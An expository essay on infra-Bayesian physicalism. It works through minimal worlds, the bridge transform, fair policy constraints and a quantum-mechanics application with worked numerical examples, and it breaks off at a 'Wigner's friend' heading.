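Suppose that, under every policy, the agent's values give each world at least as much expected utility as any world it contains. The agent can then ignore every world that isn't minimal. The proof is short for a hypothesis with finitely many worlds.

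Take any policy, and let w be a world in the hypothesis where its expected utility is lowest. If w is minimal, there is nothing to prove. If it isn't, the hypothesis includes a smaller world w₁ that w contains. By the condition, the policy does no better in w₁ than in w. It can't do worse either, since w already had the lowest value, so the two values are equal. If w₁ isn't minimal, the same step leads to a still smaller world w₂ with the same value, and so on. Each world in the sequence is smaller than the one before, so none appears twice. Since the hypothesis has finitely many worlds, the sequence must end, and it can only end at a minimal world. That world has the same value as w. For every policy π, therefore,

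min { E(u; π, w) : w in H } = min { E(u; π, w) : w a minimal world of H }.

This holds for each hypothesis separately, so the prior-weighted sum of the minimums is also the same, and the agent adopts the same policy.

How much work this saves depends on the hypothesis. If each of 20 branches may or may not exist, there are 1,048,576 combinations, but only the world with none of the 20 is minimal. If at least one of the 20 must exist, there are 20 minimal worlds. If at least ten must exist, there are 184,756, one for each way of choosing ten branches from 20.

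The idea also covers worlds that leave B to chance. A world where B has a probability of 0.3 counts as containing one where the probability is 0.02, because deleting B in some cases turns the first into the second. The hypothesis that limited the probability to between 0.02 and 0.3 therefore has one minimal world, the one with probability 0.02, where policy 1 is worth 7. But that hypothesis contains infinitely many worlds, so the proof for finite hypotheses doesn't apply to it.

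### What infinite hypotheses need

An infinite hypothesis may have no minimal worlds. Suppose there are infinitely many optional branches, B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, instead of one. Under the hypothesis, A exists and so do all but finitely many of the B branches. Policy 1 yields 5 in A, 50 in B₁, 25 in B₂, and half as much in each later branch as in the one before it.

With every branch present, policy 1 is worth 105. Without B₁ it is worth 55, and without B₁ and B₂ it is worth 30. However many branches are missing, removing one more still leaves a world that satisfies the hypothesis. The values approach 5, but the world with only A isn't in the set, and the set has no minimal world whose value the agent could use instead.

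The proof can be repaired by adding a condition on the hypothesis. For any collection of its worlds in which, of any two, one contains the other, the hypothesis must include a world that all of them contain. Zorn's lemma then implies that every world in the hypothesis is minimal or contains a minimal one. That minimal world is no better for any policy than the world containing it, so the lower limit over the minimal worlds equals the lower limit over the whole set. Appel's proof about minimal points also uses Zorn's lemma.

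Adding the world with only A to the endless list supplies the missing bottom. This doesn't change the score, because the values were already approaching 5. But the score would drop sharply if utility jumped at the limit. Suppose policy 1 yielded 5 in A plus a flat 50 whenever infinitely many of the other branches existed. Every world in the original hypothesis would then be worth 55, and adding the world with only A would cut the score to 5. Filling in limits is safe when utility is continuous, because worlds close to the limit then have values close to the limit's value.

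The range from 0.02 to 0.3 poses no difficulty because it includes its lower end and policy 1's value changes smoothly with the probability.

### When extra content does harm

Suppose policy 1 yields −100 in B instead of 100. It is then worth 5 if only A exists and −95 if B exists too, so the larger world decides its score. An agent that checked only the minimal world would score policy 1 at 5, which is 100 too high.

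This agent would still choose policy 2, but only by luck. If policy 1 yielded 7 in A, the agent would compare 7 with 6 and choose policy 1. The full calculation gives −93 for policy 1 and 6 for policy 2, so policy 2 is better.

Adding a constant to make all the utilities positive doesn't help. With 100 added to the utility of every world, policy 1 is worth 107 in the smaller world and 7 in the larger one, so the larger world still decides. The choice depends on how the two worlds compare, not on the sign of the numbers. Leaving out mixtures is still safe in this example, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, whether the values are positive or negative.

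The 2021 theory of Kosoy and Appel excludes such cases through its monotonicity principle.

### Different policies can have different worst worlds

In the original example, the world with only A gives both policies their lowest value. Often no single world gives every policy its lowest value. Kosoy's thesis discusses an example, the Ellsberg paradox, in which people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red the same as a $100 bet on black, but they value both bets less when the ball comes from the unknown urn. A Bayesian whose utility is linear in money would not do this, because the values of the two bets on any one urn would have to add up to $100.

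An agent with a set of distributions can value each bet by its worst case. If it assumes that between 30 and 70 of the balls in the unknown urn are red, a bet on red is worth $30, because the worst case has 30 red balls. A bet on black is also worth $30, but its worst case has 70 red balls.

The same thing can happen with minimal worlds. Suppose the two-branch example has a third branch, C, and the hypothesis guarantees that at least one of B and C exists. In C, policy 1 yields 2 and policy 2 yields 50.

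| World | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 105 | 6 |
| A and C | 7 | 56 |
| A, B and C | 107 | 56 |

Both worlds with two branches are minimal. Policy 1 has its lowest value, 7, in the world with C, and policy 2 has its lowest value, 6, in the world with B, so the agent chooses policy 1. It couldn't have found this choice by picking one worst world in advance and looking for the best policy there. If it had picked the world with C, which decides policy 1's score, it would have chosen policy 2, which does far better in that world.

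B and C both affect the choice, even though neither is certain to exist. A branch drops out of the calculation when no minimal world contains it. If at least one of several branches is guaranteed to exist, all of them stay in the calculation.

When the worst worlds differ, the agent may also gain by choosing at random. Kosoy notes that a random decision can have a strictly better worst case than any definite one, which never happens for a Bayesian. If the agent follows policy 1 with probability 0.34 and policy 2 otherwise, it can expect about 39 in either minimal world, compared with a guarantee of 7 from policy 1 alone.

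This works only if the hypothesis guarantees that whether B and C exist doesn't depend on how the random choice turns out. If it might depend on that, the hypothesis includes a world where only C exists when the agent ends up with policy 1 and only B exists when it ends up with policy 2. The random choice is then worth an average of 7 and 6, and the agent does better to take policy 1 outright.

### Ignoring a branch is different from disbelieving in it

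When the agent's values satisfy the condition on larger worlds, a branch that no hypothesis guarantees, alone or as one of several alternatives, doesn't affect its choice. The agent can ignore such a branch without believing that it doesn't exist.

The usual explanation of the maximin rule encourages that reading. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that it is as if an adversary selected a distribution from the set. Taken literally, this would mean the agent thinks that something removed B to hurt it. But in her thesis, Kosoy explains that the "opponent" in the maximin rule is only a mathematical way to represent aversion to Knightian uncertainty, whereas the opponent in a game is an actual agent or algorithm.

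The difference affects which bets the agent accepts. Suppose the agent in the two-branch example follows policy 2, and someone in A offers it a bet that gains it 1 if B doesn't exist and loses it 3 if B does. An agent that was sure B didn't exist would accept, expecting 7 instead of 6. The infra-Bayesian agent declines because the bet lowers its guarantee from 6 to 3. It also declines the opposite bet, which gains 1 if B exists and loses 3 if it doesn't.

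These refusals are consistent with the argument about minimal worlds. The bet changes what happens in A, so the world where the agent wins and the world where it loses each contain something the other lacks. Both are minimal, and the agent has to check both. It can ignore B only when B is added to a world that is otherwise the same.

The agent also takes B into account if it gives any weight to a hypothesis that guarantees B exists. Suppose it gives a prior probability of 0.9 to the original hypothesis, which leaves open whether B exists, and 0.1 to a second hypothesis, which guarantees that B exists. Policy 1 then scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 105 = 15 and policy 2 scores 6, so the agent now chooses policy 1.

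It would do so for any weight above 0.01 on the second hypothesis, the same threshold as the Bayesian's. In this choice, the agent acts like a Bayesian whose probability for B equals the total weight of the hypotheses that guarantee it. But the Bayesian has to divide all its probability between B existing and B not existing, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent can leave 0.9 of its weight uncommitted, and that part does not count towards policy 1's extra 100.

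A second hypothesis also gives the agent a reason to respond to evidence. Suppose B, if it exists, sends a signal that reaches A before the agent acts. A third policy is to follow policy 1 if the signal arrives and policy 2 if it doesn't. This policy is worth 6 if only A exists and 105 if both branches do. With the same prior weights, it scores 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 105 = 15.9, which is higher than either of the other policies.

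If the agent had only the hypothesis that leaves B open, waiting for the signal would score 6, the same as following policy 2 regardless of the signal. The maximin rule doesn't break such ties, so the agent could receive the signal from B, continue with policy 2, and forgo 99 units without violating the rule.

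## Working out which computations a universe must be running

The two-branch example listed what each world contains, but a theory of physics describes only particles or fields. An agent that cares about what happens in a universe has to infer it from that description. Infra-Bayesian physicalism describes what happens in terms of computations. Its central operation, the bridge transform, takes the agent's beliefs about physics and about the outputs of programs, and derives which computations the universe must be running. It leaves open whether any others are running, which is why the smallest worlds matter.

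### Hypotheses without a built-in observer

The first version of infra-Bayesianism kept the agent separate from its environment, so its hypotheses had to predict the agent's observations. The laws of physics don't do that by themselves, because they don't describe any particular agent's sensors. Kosoy explained to AXRP that the agent also needs "bridge rules", which translate the quantities in the laws into what its sensors register. The laws may be short, but translating quantum fields into the pixels of one particular camera is enormously complicated.

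An agent that prefers simple hypotheses, and whose hypotheses cover only its own stream of observations, can take contrived physical laws seriously. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black. The agent considers the hypothesis that physics is normal until every pixel is black, at which point a constant of nature changes. "All black" is very simple to describe in terms of pixels, so the extra clause makes the hypothesis only slightly more complex. In terms of physics, the event is an intricate arrangement of matter in one place, and a law that singled it out would be absurdly contrived. The agent also can't use theories about its own origins, such as evolution and cosmology, because they describe what happened before it existed.

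The length of the bridge rules may matter little in practice, because an ideal predictor that favours simple hypotheses can make up for a thousand-bit rule after only roughly a thousand bits' worth of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel reply that learning to act can be much slower than learning to predict. For example, an agent rewarded only for entering the right n-bit password needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, although the password adds only n bits to the description of the world.

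A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from outside, with no observer built in. The agent knows its own source code and searches the universe described by the hypothesis for places where that code runs. If it finds one, the agent should expect, under that hypothesis, to see the inputs the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere, Kosoy said, the agent can more or less ignore that universe. The search needs a definition of what it means for a physical universe to run a program.

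### Programs, physical states and what physics fixes

Suppose a program tests whether a certain very large number is prime, and outputs 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The agent hasn't done the calculation. The physical universe contains a lamp that may or may not be wired to a computer running the test.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Γ | The set of computational universes; each member, y, gives an output for every program | {0, 1} |
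| Φ | The set of physical states; each member, φ, describes a whole physical history | {on, off} |
| Θ | The joint belief about which y goes with which φ | "The lamp is on exactly when the output is 1" |
| α | The set of computational universes that physics cannot tell apart | {0}, {1} or {0, 1} |

Γ grows with the number of programs. Three programs with two possible outputs each give eight computational universes, and at most one of them has all the outputs right. A computational universe lists an output even for a program that never stops running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats this as harmless, since no physical event could contradict that output.

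The joint belief Θ is an ordinary infra-Bayesian hypothesis about pairs (y, φ), in the loss form. Missing weight counts as the best possible outcome, so removing weight from a measure in Θ can never make the worst case worse. By definition, Θ includes every measure that can be obtained by removing weight from one of its members.

The set α represents what the universe has "computed". If every y in α gives a program the same output, physics fixes that output, and the program is realised. If members of α give different outputs, nothing physical depends on which output is correct. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates this with 7 × 9. If the answer is 16 in one member of α and 42 in another, then nobody has ever typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a grid of seven rows and nine columns.

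A smaller α therefore means that more computations are realised. Physics fixes the output of every program when α contains only y, and of no program when α is the whole of Γ.

Between these extremes, α need not divide programs into those that are running and those that aren't. For example, two programs might each output 0 or 1. If physics shows only whether their outputs match, and they do, α contains the universe where both outputs are 0 and the one where both are 1. The fact that the outputs match is then realised, though neither program is realised by itself. A single program with three possible outputs can also be partly realised, if physics rules out only one of them.

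### The bridge transform

The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is a set of measures on triples (y, α, φ). By Definition 1.1 in Kosoy and Appel's theory, a measure θ belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight to a triple (y, α, φ) only if y is in α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr(χ(s × id)∗θ) is in Θ.

The expression in the second condition stands for three steps. Starting with θ, (s × id)∗ replaces each computational universe y with s(y) and leaves α and φ alone. Then χ deletes the weight on any triple where s(y) isn't in α. Finally, pr discards α and adds up the weights that now fall on the same pair. Written out, the weight that remains on a pair (y′, φ) is

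Σ { θ(y, α, φ) : s(y) = y′ and y′ is in α }.

Under the first condition, physics never rules out the true computational universe. The second supports the claim that the members of α are physically indistinguishable. If so, the agent could replace the true outputs with those of any other member of α without changing the physical state, and Θ should already allow the result. The function s makes this replacement, and the condition covers every such replacement because it applies to every s.

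Often Θ is a list of possible pairs, with complete Knightian uncertainty about which of them is actual. Br(Θ) then allows a triple (y, α, φ) exactly when y is in α and, for every y′ in α, the pair (y′, φ) is on the list. This condition is necessary because an s that sends everything to y′ moves the weight on the triple to (y′, φ), and the result is outside Θ if that pair isn't on the list. It is sufficient because any s either moves the weight to a pair on the list or deletes it.

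### One program and a lamp

The test is enough to work out the lamp example for three different beliefs.

| What the agent believes | Pairs on the list | Triples that the transform allows |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp shows the output | (0, off), (1, on) | (0, {0}, off), (1, {1}, on) |
| The lamp is off whatever the output | (0, off), (1, off) | (0, {0}, off), (1, {1}, off), (0, {0, 1}, off), (1, {0, 1}, off) |
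| The lamp is off and the output is 1 | (1, off) | (1, {1}, off) |

If the lamp shows the program's output, the program is realised. The triple (1, {0, 1}, on) would leave it unrealised, but that triple is ruled out because changing the output from 1 to 0 gives the pair (0, on), a lit lamp with an output of 0, which the agent regards as impossible.

If the lamp stays off whatever the output, the exchange causes no conflict, and the transform allows both triples in which the program is realised and triples in which it isn't. So the program may be running, but it doesn't have to be.

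A lamp can also be an unreliable record. Suppose it is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.3 if the output is 0, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. The program can then be unrealised with probability at most 0.4, which is the sum of two bounds. If s turns every output into 1, the weight on unrealised triples with the lamp off ends up on (1, off), where Θ allows at most 0.1. If s turns every output into 0, the weight on unrealised triples with the lamp on ends up on (0, on), where Θ allows at most 0.3. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* proves the general rule for one program with two outputs. The greatest possible weight on "unrealised" is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two outputs' distributions over physical states, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. In this example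 the distance is 0.6, so the greatest possible weight is 0.4.

Scrambling can remove the record altogether. Suppose a technician tosses a fair coin to decide whether the lamp shows the output or its opposite, and nothing else preserves the result of the toss. The lamp is then on half the time whatever the output is, so the program need not be realised. But if the agent treats the two wirings as separate hypotheses, each with prior probability one half, the program is realised under both. So it matters that the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis before averaging, just as it takes minimums before averaging. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so there may be no common set of physical states to average over before the transform. Afterwards, the agent can discard φ because its utility depends only on y and α.

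### Why certainty makes every program run

For an agent that is sure the output is 1, the program counts as realised even though the lamp is off and there may be no computer running the test. The only triple that would leave the program unrealised is (1, {0, 1}, off). This triple is excluded because exchanging 1 for 0 gives the pair (0, off), which the agent has ruled out on mathematical grounds. The result doesn't depend on the physical state. Kosoy has said that the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes.

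Whether a computation is running would then seem to depend on what somebody knows. Kosoy and Appel respond that an agent is part of the physical universe, so once it has learned the output, its memory is a physical record of that output. A second agent who knows that the first one reasons correctly should agree that the output has left a trace. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* likewise concludes that a hypothesis can't include the answer to 7 × 9 unless something somewhere computes it. An agent can still know something about an output, such as that it is above 50, without the full computation being realised. Kosoy and Appel's response is less convincing for an agent that is certain and wrong, since the true output need not be recorded anywhere. They leave the question of objectivity open.

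The problem remains when the agent is uncertain and uses ordinary probabilities. Suppose a Bayesian gives each output a probability of one half and believes that the lamp is off in either case. Take any measure in the bridge transform whose weights add up to 1. If s leaves everything unchanged, condition 2 requires a weight of exactly one half on each output. Now let s turn every output into 0. The half already on 0 stays there, and any unrealised weight on 1 is added to it. But Θ allows at most one half on 0, so there was no unrealised weight on 1. The same argument with the outputs reversed shows that there was none on 0. The program is therefore realised with certainty, although the agent has no idea what the output is and nothing physical depends on the output.

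The argument doesn't cover measures with missing weight, which can leave the program unrealised with a weight of up to one half. Kosoy writes that, "more or less", all programs are always running under Bayesian hypotheses.

Knightian uncertainty removes the obstacle because Θ then contains a measure with all its weight on 0 and another with all its weight on 1. An exchange can move all the weight from one output to the other and stay in Θ. The theory therefore needs sets of distributions to distinguish programs that run from programs that don't, whether or not they also help with learning.

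### Extra computation is never ruled out

In the lamp example, whenever the transform allowed the program to be unrealised, it also allowed the program to be realised. More generally, if Br(Θ) allows a triple (y, α, φ), it also allows (y, α′, φ) for any subset α′ of α that contains y.

The proof follows directly from the definition. If we take a measure θ in Br(Θ) and move some of its weight from (y, α, φ) to (y, α′, φ), where α′ is a subset of α containing y, condition 1 still holds because y is in α′. Condition 2 must hold for every function s. Before the move, this weight survived the deletion step if s(y) was in α. Now it survives only if s(y) is in α′, which is at least as strict, so the result of the deletion either stays the same or loses weight. That result is still in Θ, because Θ includes everything obtainable from its members by removing weight.

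Kosoy and Appel state this as Proposition 2.4, and *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* proves it by the same reasoning, in terms of expected values. The proof of Proposition 2.1 includes the extreme case, in which every member of Θ has a counterpart in Br(Θ) for which α contains only y. A universe that realises every program is therefore always among the possibilities, so the transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. Proposition 2.7 limits how large α can be, since α can't contain a computational universe that Θ rules out for the given physical state.

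Kosoy and Appel wanted this asymmetry. A hypothesis about tables and lamps leaves out the atoms, whose arrangement might depend on programs that make no difference to the tables and lamps. If the hypothesis treated those programs as unrealised, a more detailed description would have to contradict it, even if the two agreed on everything else. Leaving open whether extra programs are running ensures that adding detail only narrows the possibilities.

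*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* defines a "conservative" bridge transform that lacks this guarantee, so the key fact holds for the 2021 transform but not for this one. Roughly, it starts from the members of Br(Θ) that realise as little as possible. If the lamp is off whatever the program outputs, the transform implies that the program definitely isn't running. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program definitely is running. New information normally only eliminates possibilities, but here it has introduced one.

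The key fact lets us say precisely when one world contains another. When two triples share the same y and φ, the one with the smaller α contains the other, because it realises everything the other does and possibly more. If the agent's utility never falls as α shrinks, the reduction to minimal worlds applies, and the worlds with the largest sets α determine each policy's score. Because Γ and Φ are finite and Br(Θ) is closed, every member of Br(Θ) contains one that realises as little as possible, so the reduction cannot fail through an endless sequence of ever smaller worlds.

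In the two-branch example, the agent could ignore branch B only if the hypothesis left it open. With the bridge transform, a computation is optional by default. It stays in the minimal worlds only if changing its output would require changing the physics the agent believes in.

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if the primality test is realised and 0 if it isn't. The agent scores the reliable lamp at 1, the lamp that is always off at 0, and the unreliable lamp at 0.6. The possibility that somebody is running the test out of sight doesn't raise any of these scores.

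An agent with the opposite utility, 0 if the test is realised and 1 if it isn't, scores all three lamps at 0. It can't rule the test out, so the test is always realised in its worst case. Kosoy and Appel prove a general version of this as Proposition 3.1. Whatever an agent's utility function is, its scores are the same as if each world were only as good as the worst of the worlds that contain it. The monotonicity principle requires the agent's utility function to have this form already.

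### Holding the agent to a policy

So far nothing has been said about what the agent does. Its own program is one of the programs in Γ, or several of them, one for each situation it might face, and a computational universe specifies what it does in each. To score a policy π, the agent keeps only the pairs (y, α) in which its program behaves as π prescribes. With loss L on a scale from 0 to 1, and prior probability pᵢ for hypothesis Θᵢ, the score is

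V(π) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ × max { Σ θ(y, α, φ) L(y, α) : θ in Br(Θᵢ) },

where the inner sum includes only triples whose (y, α) is consistent with π. The triples left out contribute no loss, so a world that violates the policy can't be the worst case, just like a world with a false prediction under the Nirvana trick.

Kosoy and Appel reject the obvious test of consistency, which requires the agent's program in y to do what π prescribes after every possible history (a record of past actions and observations). This test would hold the agent responsible for copies with fake memories. Someone could start the program with a forged record of ten years that never took place, and the policy's score would then depend on what it does with that record. An agent learns by relying on its memory, and no guarantee about learning is possible if the agent is judged on its response to every memory anyone might invent.

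Their "fair" constraint applies only to some histories. A history h counts, for a given pair (y, α), if it meets two conditions:

1. For every earlier decision recorded in h, every computational universe in α has the agent's program take the action that h records.
2. Some complete history that begins with h is compatible with y, so that the agent's computer hasn't returned outputs that contradict it.

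The pair (y, α) is consistent with π if the program in y follows π after every history that counts.

The first condition means that the agent's earlier decisions are realised computations and came out as the agent remembers. In the forged record, the universe never ran the agent on those ten years of inputs, so physics doesn't fix what the agent would have done, and the history doesn't count. The second condition fails, and the agent is excused, if, for example, its calculator has returned 64 for 7 × 9. If the second condition holds, the first decision always counts, because there are no earlier decisions to check.

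Suppose an agent chooses the left or the right door, sees a green or a red light, and then presses a button or doesn't. The policy is to go left and always press. In the computational universe y, the program goes left but doesn't press after seeing green. If α also contains universes in which the program goes right, the choice of door isn't realised, so only the first decision counts and y is consistent with the policy. If α shrinks until the program goes left in all its universes, the history "left, green" also counts, and y violates the policy.

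Before the policy is imposed, adding computation to a possible world always gives another possible world. This key fact no longer always holds afterwards, because the added computation can make more histories count, and the larger world may then fail a test that the smaller one passed.

The conclusion about minimal worlds still holds, because moving to a world that realises less never violates the policy. As α grows, fewer histories count, so a pair that was consistent with the policy stays consistent. Kosoy and Appel use this step in their proof of Corollary 4.3. They check that the loss, with policy-violating worlds set to zero, still never falls as α grows, which lets them ignore the worlds that the transform added by making α smaller. Their proof concerns one particular loss function, but the step works for any loss that is never negative and never falls as α grows. For an agent with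 such a loss, the worlds that realise least still decide each policy's score.

### A choice worked through from start to finish

The agent now has one choice, to press a button or wait. Pressing runs the primality test and shows the output on the lamp. If the agent waits, the lamp stays off. There are four computational universes, one for each combination of the agent's action and the test's output, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about both the action and the output. It gains 1 unit of utility if the test is realised and loses 0.1 if it presses.

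If the agent presses, the physical state reveals both the action and the output, so the set α has one member and the test is realised. If the agent waits, the physical state reveals only the action, and α may contain both outputs or just the true one.

| Policy | Utility if the test is realised | Utility if it isn't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.9 | ruled out | 0.9 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |

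The agent presses the button. Waiting would be better if somebody elsewhere were running the test, and the transform allows for that, but the hypothesis doesn't guarantee it. If the agent instead believed that a second laboratory displays the output regardless, the test would be realised under both policies. Waiting would then score 1, so the agent would wait.

The same example shows what goes wrong if the agent is certain of its own behaviour. Suppose Θ includes only pairs in which it presses. No world is then consistent with the policy of waiting, so that policy has no loss and scores 1. This beats the 0.9 for pressing, so the agent waits, because it was certain that it would press. To compare policies sensibly, it needs Knightian uncertainty about its own action as well as about the outputs of other programs.

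### Agreement with the older theory

Kosoy and Appel call their definition of the fair constraint tentative. One result in its favour is that a policy's score doesn't depend on what the policy does with memories of actions it would never have taken.

Corollary 4.3 tests the bridge transform and the constraint together. It takes a hypothesis of the older kind, in which a fixed boundary separates the agent from its environment, and translates it into physicalist terms. The programs are the agent's responses to each history, the physical states are complete histories of actions and observations, and Θ doesn't restrict the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel prove that if the agent cares only about its own history, every policy has the same expected loss as in the older theory. In the worlds that determine this loss, the only realised computations are the agent's responses along the history that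 actually occurs. A similar result holds for agents that use a computer, as long as the other programs it runs aren't entangled with the agent's own.

The proof requires the older hypothesis to be causal, meaning that what happens can't depend on what the agent would have done in situations that don't arise. Counterfactual mugging breaks this condition. If the coin lands tails, the predictor must still find out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and may do so by running the agent's program on that input. The physicalist agent's program then runs in two places, after tails and in the simulation of heads. An agent that cares only about its own experiences can incur the loss from the simulated payment, although no money changes hands. Kosoy and Appel expect that agents with less selfish values can avoid this discrepancy, but haven't proved it.

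## Applying the method to quantum branches, copies and Boltzmann brains

Quantum mechanics is the main physical theory on which infra-Bayesian physicalism has been tested. Physicists disagree about how many branches there are. On the Copenhagen interpretation, a measurement collapses the quantum state to fit the result, and only that result occurs. On the many-worlds interpretation, nothing collapses, and every result occurs in its own branch. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) models an agent that observes a quantum system and uses Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform to work out which copies of the agent the universe must contain.

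### What the Born rule leaves open

Quantum theory gives each possible result of a measurement an amplitude, which is a number that may be negative or complex. The Born rule specifies how likely each result is for a given quantum state, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum-Bayesian and Pragmatist Views of Quantum Theory* explains. Under this rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude, so results with amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64.

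An observable is a quantity that can be measured, and some observables cannot be measured together. For example, a physicist can prepare a particle whose spin has an even chance of being measured as "up" along a vertical axis and also an even chance along a horizontal one. Quantum theory gives a probability for each result but no joint probability for the two, because no single measurement yields both.

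The 2024 model treats this gap as Knightian uncertainty. Every observable has an outcome, and each observable's outcome probabilities obey the Born rule. The hypothesis includes every joint distribution that agrees with those probabilities, whatever its correlations.

An invented case with two experiences, X and Y, shows how an unknown joint distribution affects a choice. Each experience occurs with probability 0.5, and the agent knows nothing about how they are correlated. The last two columns give the expected utility for an agent that wants at least one of the experiences and for one that wants both.

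| How X and Y go together | Neither | Exactly one | Both | Wants at least one | Wants both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Never together | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probability that at least one experience occurs can be anything from 0.5 to 1. The worst case is that X and Y always occur together for an agent that wants at least one, and that they never do for an agent that wants both. An agent that values each experience at 0.5 and adds the values expects 0.5 in every row, so no row is worse than another.

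None of these agents loses when the world contains more experiences, but they disagree about which distribution is worst. All three rows are minimal worlds, because deleting an experience from any of them would push its probability below 0.5, so the condition on larger worlds doesn't determine which row the agent should use. A phrase like "the universe that computes least" doesn't determine it either until we specify what the agent values.

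### Two copies from one qubit

The agent in the model has a memory tape of fixed length. At each step it observes its environment, writes the result on the tape, and acts as its policy prescribes. The agent and its environment evolve together under the ordinary quantum laws without collapse, so the tape soon enters a superposition of different records. For each policy, the Born rule gives probabilities for every observable of the whole system, including many that no laboratory could measure. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy.

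The only computations in the model are the agent's responses to possible histories. If physics fixes what the agent does after a certain history, the universe contains a copy of the agent that has lived through that history. The bridge transform never rules out extra computation, so the highest probability that a given copy exists is always 1. The useful figure is the highest probability that no such copy exists.

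Claims 4.15 and 4.17 in the article are both false, and a single qubit (a quantum system with two basic states, 0 and 1) is enough to refute them. If true, they would make the model agree exactly with the Copenhagen interpretation. According to Claim 4.15, if a history has Born probability p, the highest probability that no copy lives through it is 1 − p. According to Claim 4.17, two copies with incompatible histories never have to exist together, so the highest probability that at least one of them is missing is 1.

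Suppose the agent looks once at a qubit that is equally likely to come out 0 or 1, and then takes action A or action B. If the memory tape were the only observable, both claims would hold. We can't tell from a tape that reads "0, then A" what the agent would have done after seeing 1, so one copy would be enough to account for the tape.

But the hypothesis also covers measurements on the agent and the qubit together, which are sensitive to both parts of the superposition at once. The counterexample to Claim 4.17 uses a measurement with three possible results. Their probabilities depend on the agent's policy:

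| Result | A after 0, A after 1 | A after 0, B after 1 | B after 0, A after 1 | B after 0, B after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Suppose the agent's policy is to take action A whether it sees 0 or 1, so the measurement is certain to give the first result. For the copy that sees 0 to be missing, physics must not determine what the agent does after 0. The same physical state must therefore also be possible under a policy that takes action B after 0. Of the two such policies, one gives the first result a quarter of the time and the other never gives it. The copy that sees 0 can therefore be missing with a probability of at most 1/4, although Claim 4.15 gives 1/2.

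The same reasoning applies to the copy that sees 1. The probability that at least one of the two copies is missing is therefore at most 1/2, whereas under Claim 4.17 it is 1.

The probabilities of this measurement are part of the hypothesis whether or not anyone carries it out, so an agent ends up with two coexisting copies just by looking at a qubit. The agent can't simplify its worst case to a single-branch universe, because no world in its hypothesis always has only one branch. The article suggests that both claims may become true in the limit as the number of possible actions grows, but it doesn't prove this.

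### What Theorem 4.19 guarantees

The article proves a weaker link with the Copenhagen interpretation. Theorem 4.19 applies to any event, meaning any set of complete histories. The highest probability that no copy experiences the event is close to 1 if the event is very unlikely under the Born rule, and close to 0 if it is very likely. The proofs imply that this highest probability lies between 1 − √(p(2 − p)) and 1 − p for an event with Born probability p.

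| Born probability of the event | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.986 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.859 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The upper limit comes from reading the memory tape and ignoring all other observables. The lower limit comes from comparing two policies that behave differently only if the event happens. The quantum states they produce differ only in the part where the event happens, and if that part is small, no measurement can reliably tell the policies apart. In the qubit example, the true value equals the lower limit. Each copy is missing at most 13.4 per cent of the time, so both exist at least 73 per cent of the time.

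The theorem assumes finitely many actions and observations, a finite number of steps, a deterministic policy, and at least two possible actions. If the agent had only one action, it would be certain of all its responses, so they would all count as realised.

These limits are tight enough that the agent can still rely on ordinary statistics. Suppose it measures 1,000 evenly balanced qubits. The Born probability that fewer than 40 per cent or more than 60 per cent come out 0 is below five in a billion. By the lower limit, the hypothesis then allows a world in which the chance that any copy sees such a record is below one in 10,000. The hypothesis also allows worlds with more copies, some of which see extremely improbable records. An agent that never loses by extra computation doesn't need to take those worlds into account.

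There is another difference from Copenhagen, which gives a partial history the same probability as the set of all its possible continuations. In the infra-Bayesian model, the universe can be more strongly committed to a copy with a partial history than to a copy with any of the continuations. The article loosely describes this as Everett branches disappearing. (Hugh Everett was the originator of the many-worlds interpretation.)

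### Choosing with several copies

A selfish agent needs some way to value a universe in which its copies fare differently. Under the monotonicity principle, an extra copy can't make things worse, so the agent's loss is that of the copy with the lowest loss. Suppose the loss is 0 for seeing 0 and 1 for seeing 1. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the expected loss is 0.5. The physicalist agent has a loss of 1 only if no copy sees 0, so its expected loss is 0.134.

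This optimism usually has no effect in the long run. Theorem 4.26 covers agents that incur a loss at every step, in an environment where the agent can always get from any state to any other. If each observation also determines the state, the lowest achievable average loss per step approaches the same value under both interpretations. A policy that is best under one is then close to best under the other.

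The losses under the two interpretations don't converge if the first observation has permanent consequences. If first seeing 1 gives the agent a loss of 1 at every later step, its average loss stays at 0.5 under Copenhagen and 0.134 under physicalism. But the agent can't undo the first observation, so the same policies remain close to optimal in the long run under both interpretations.

### Wigner's friend

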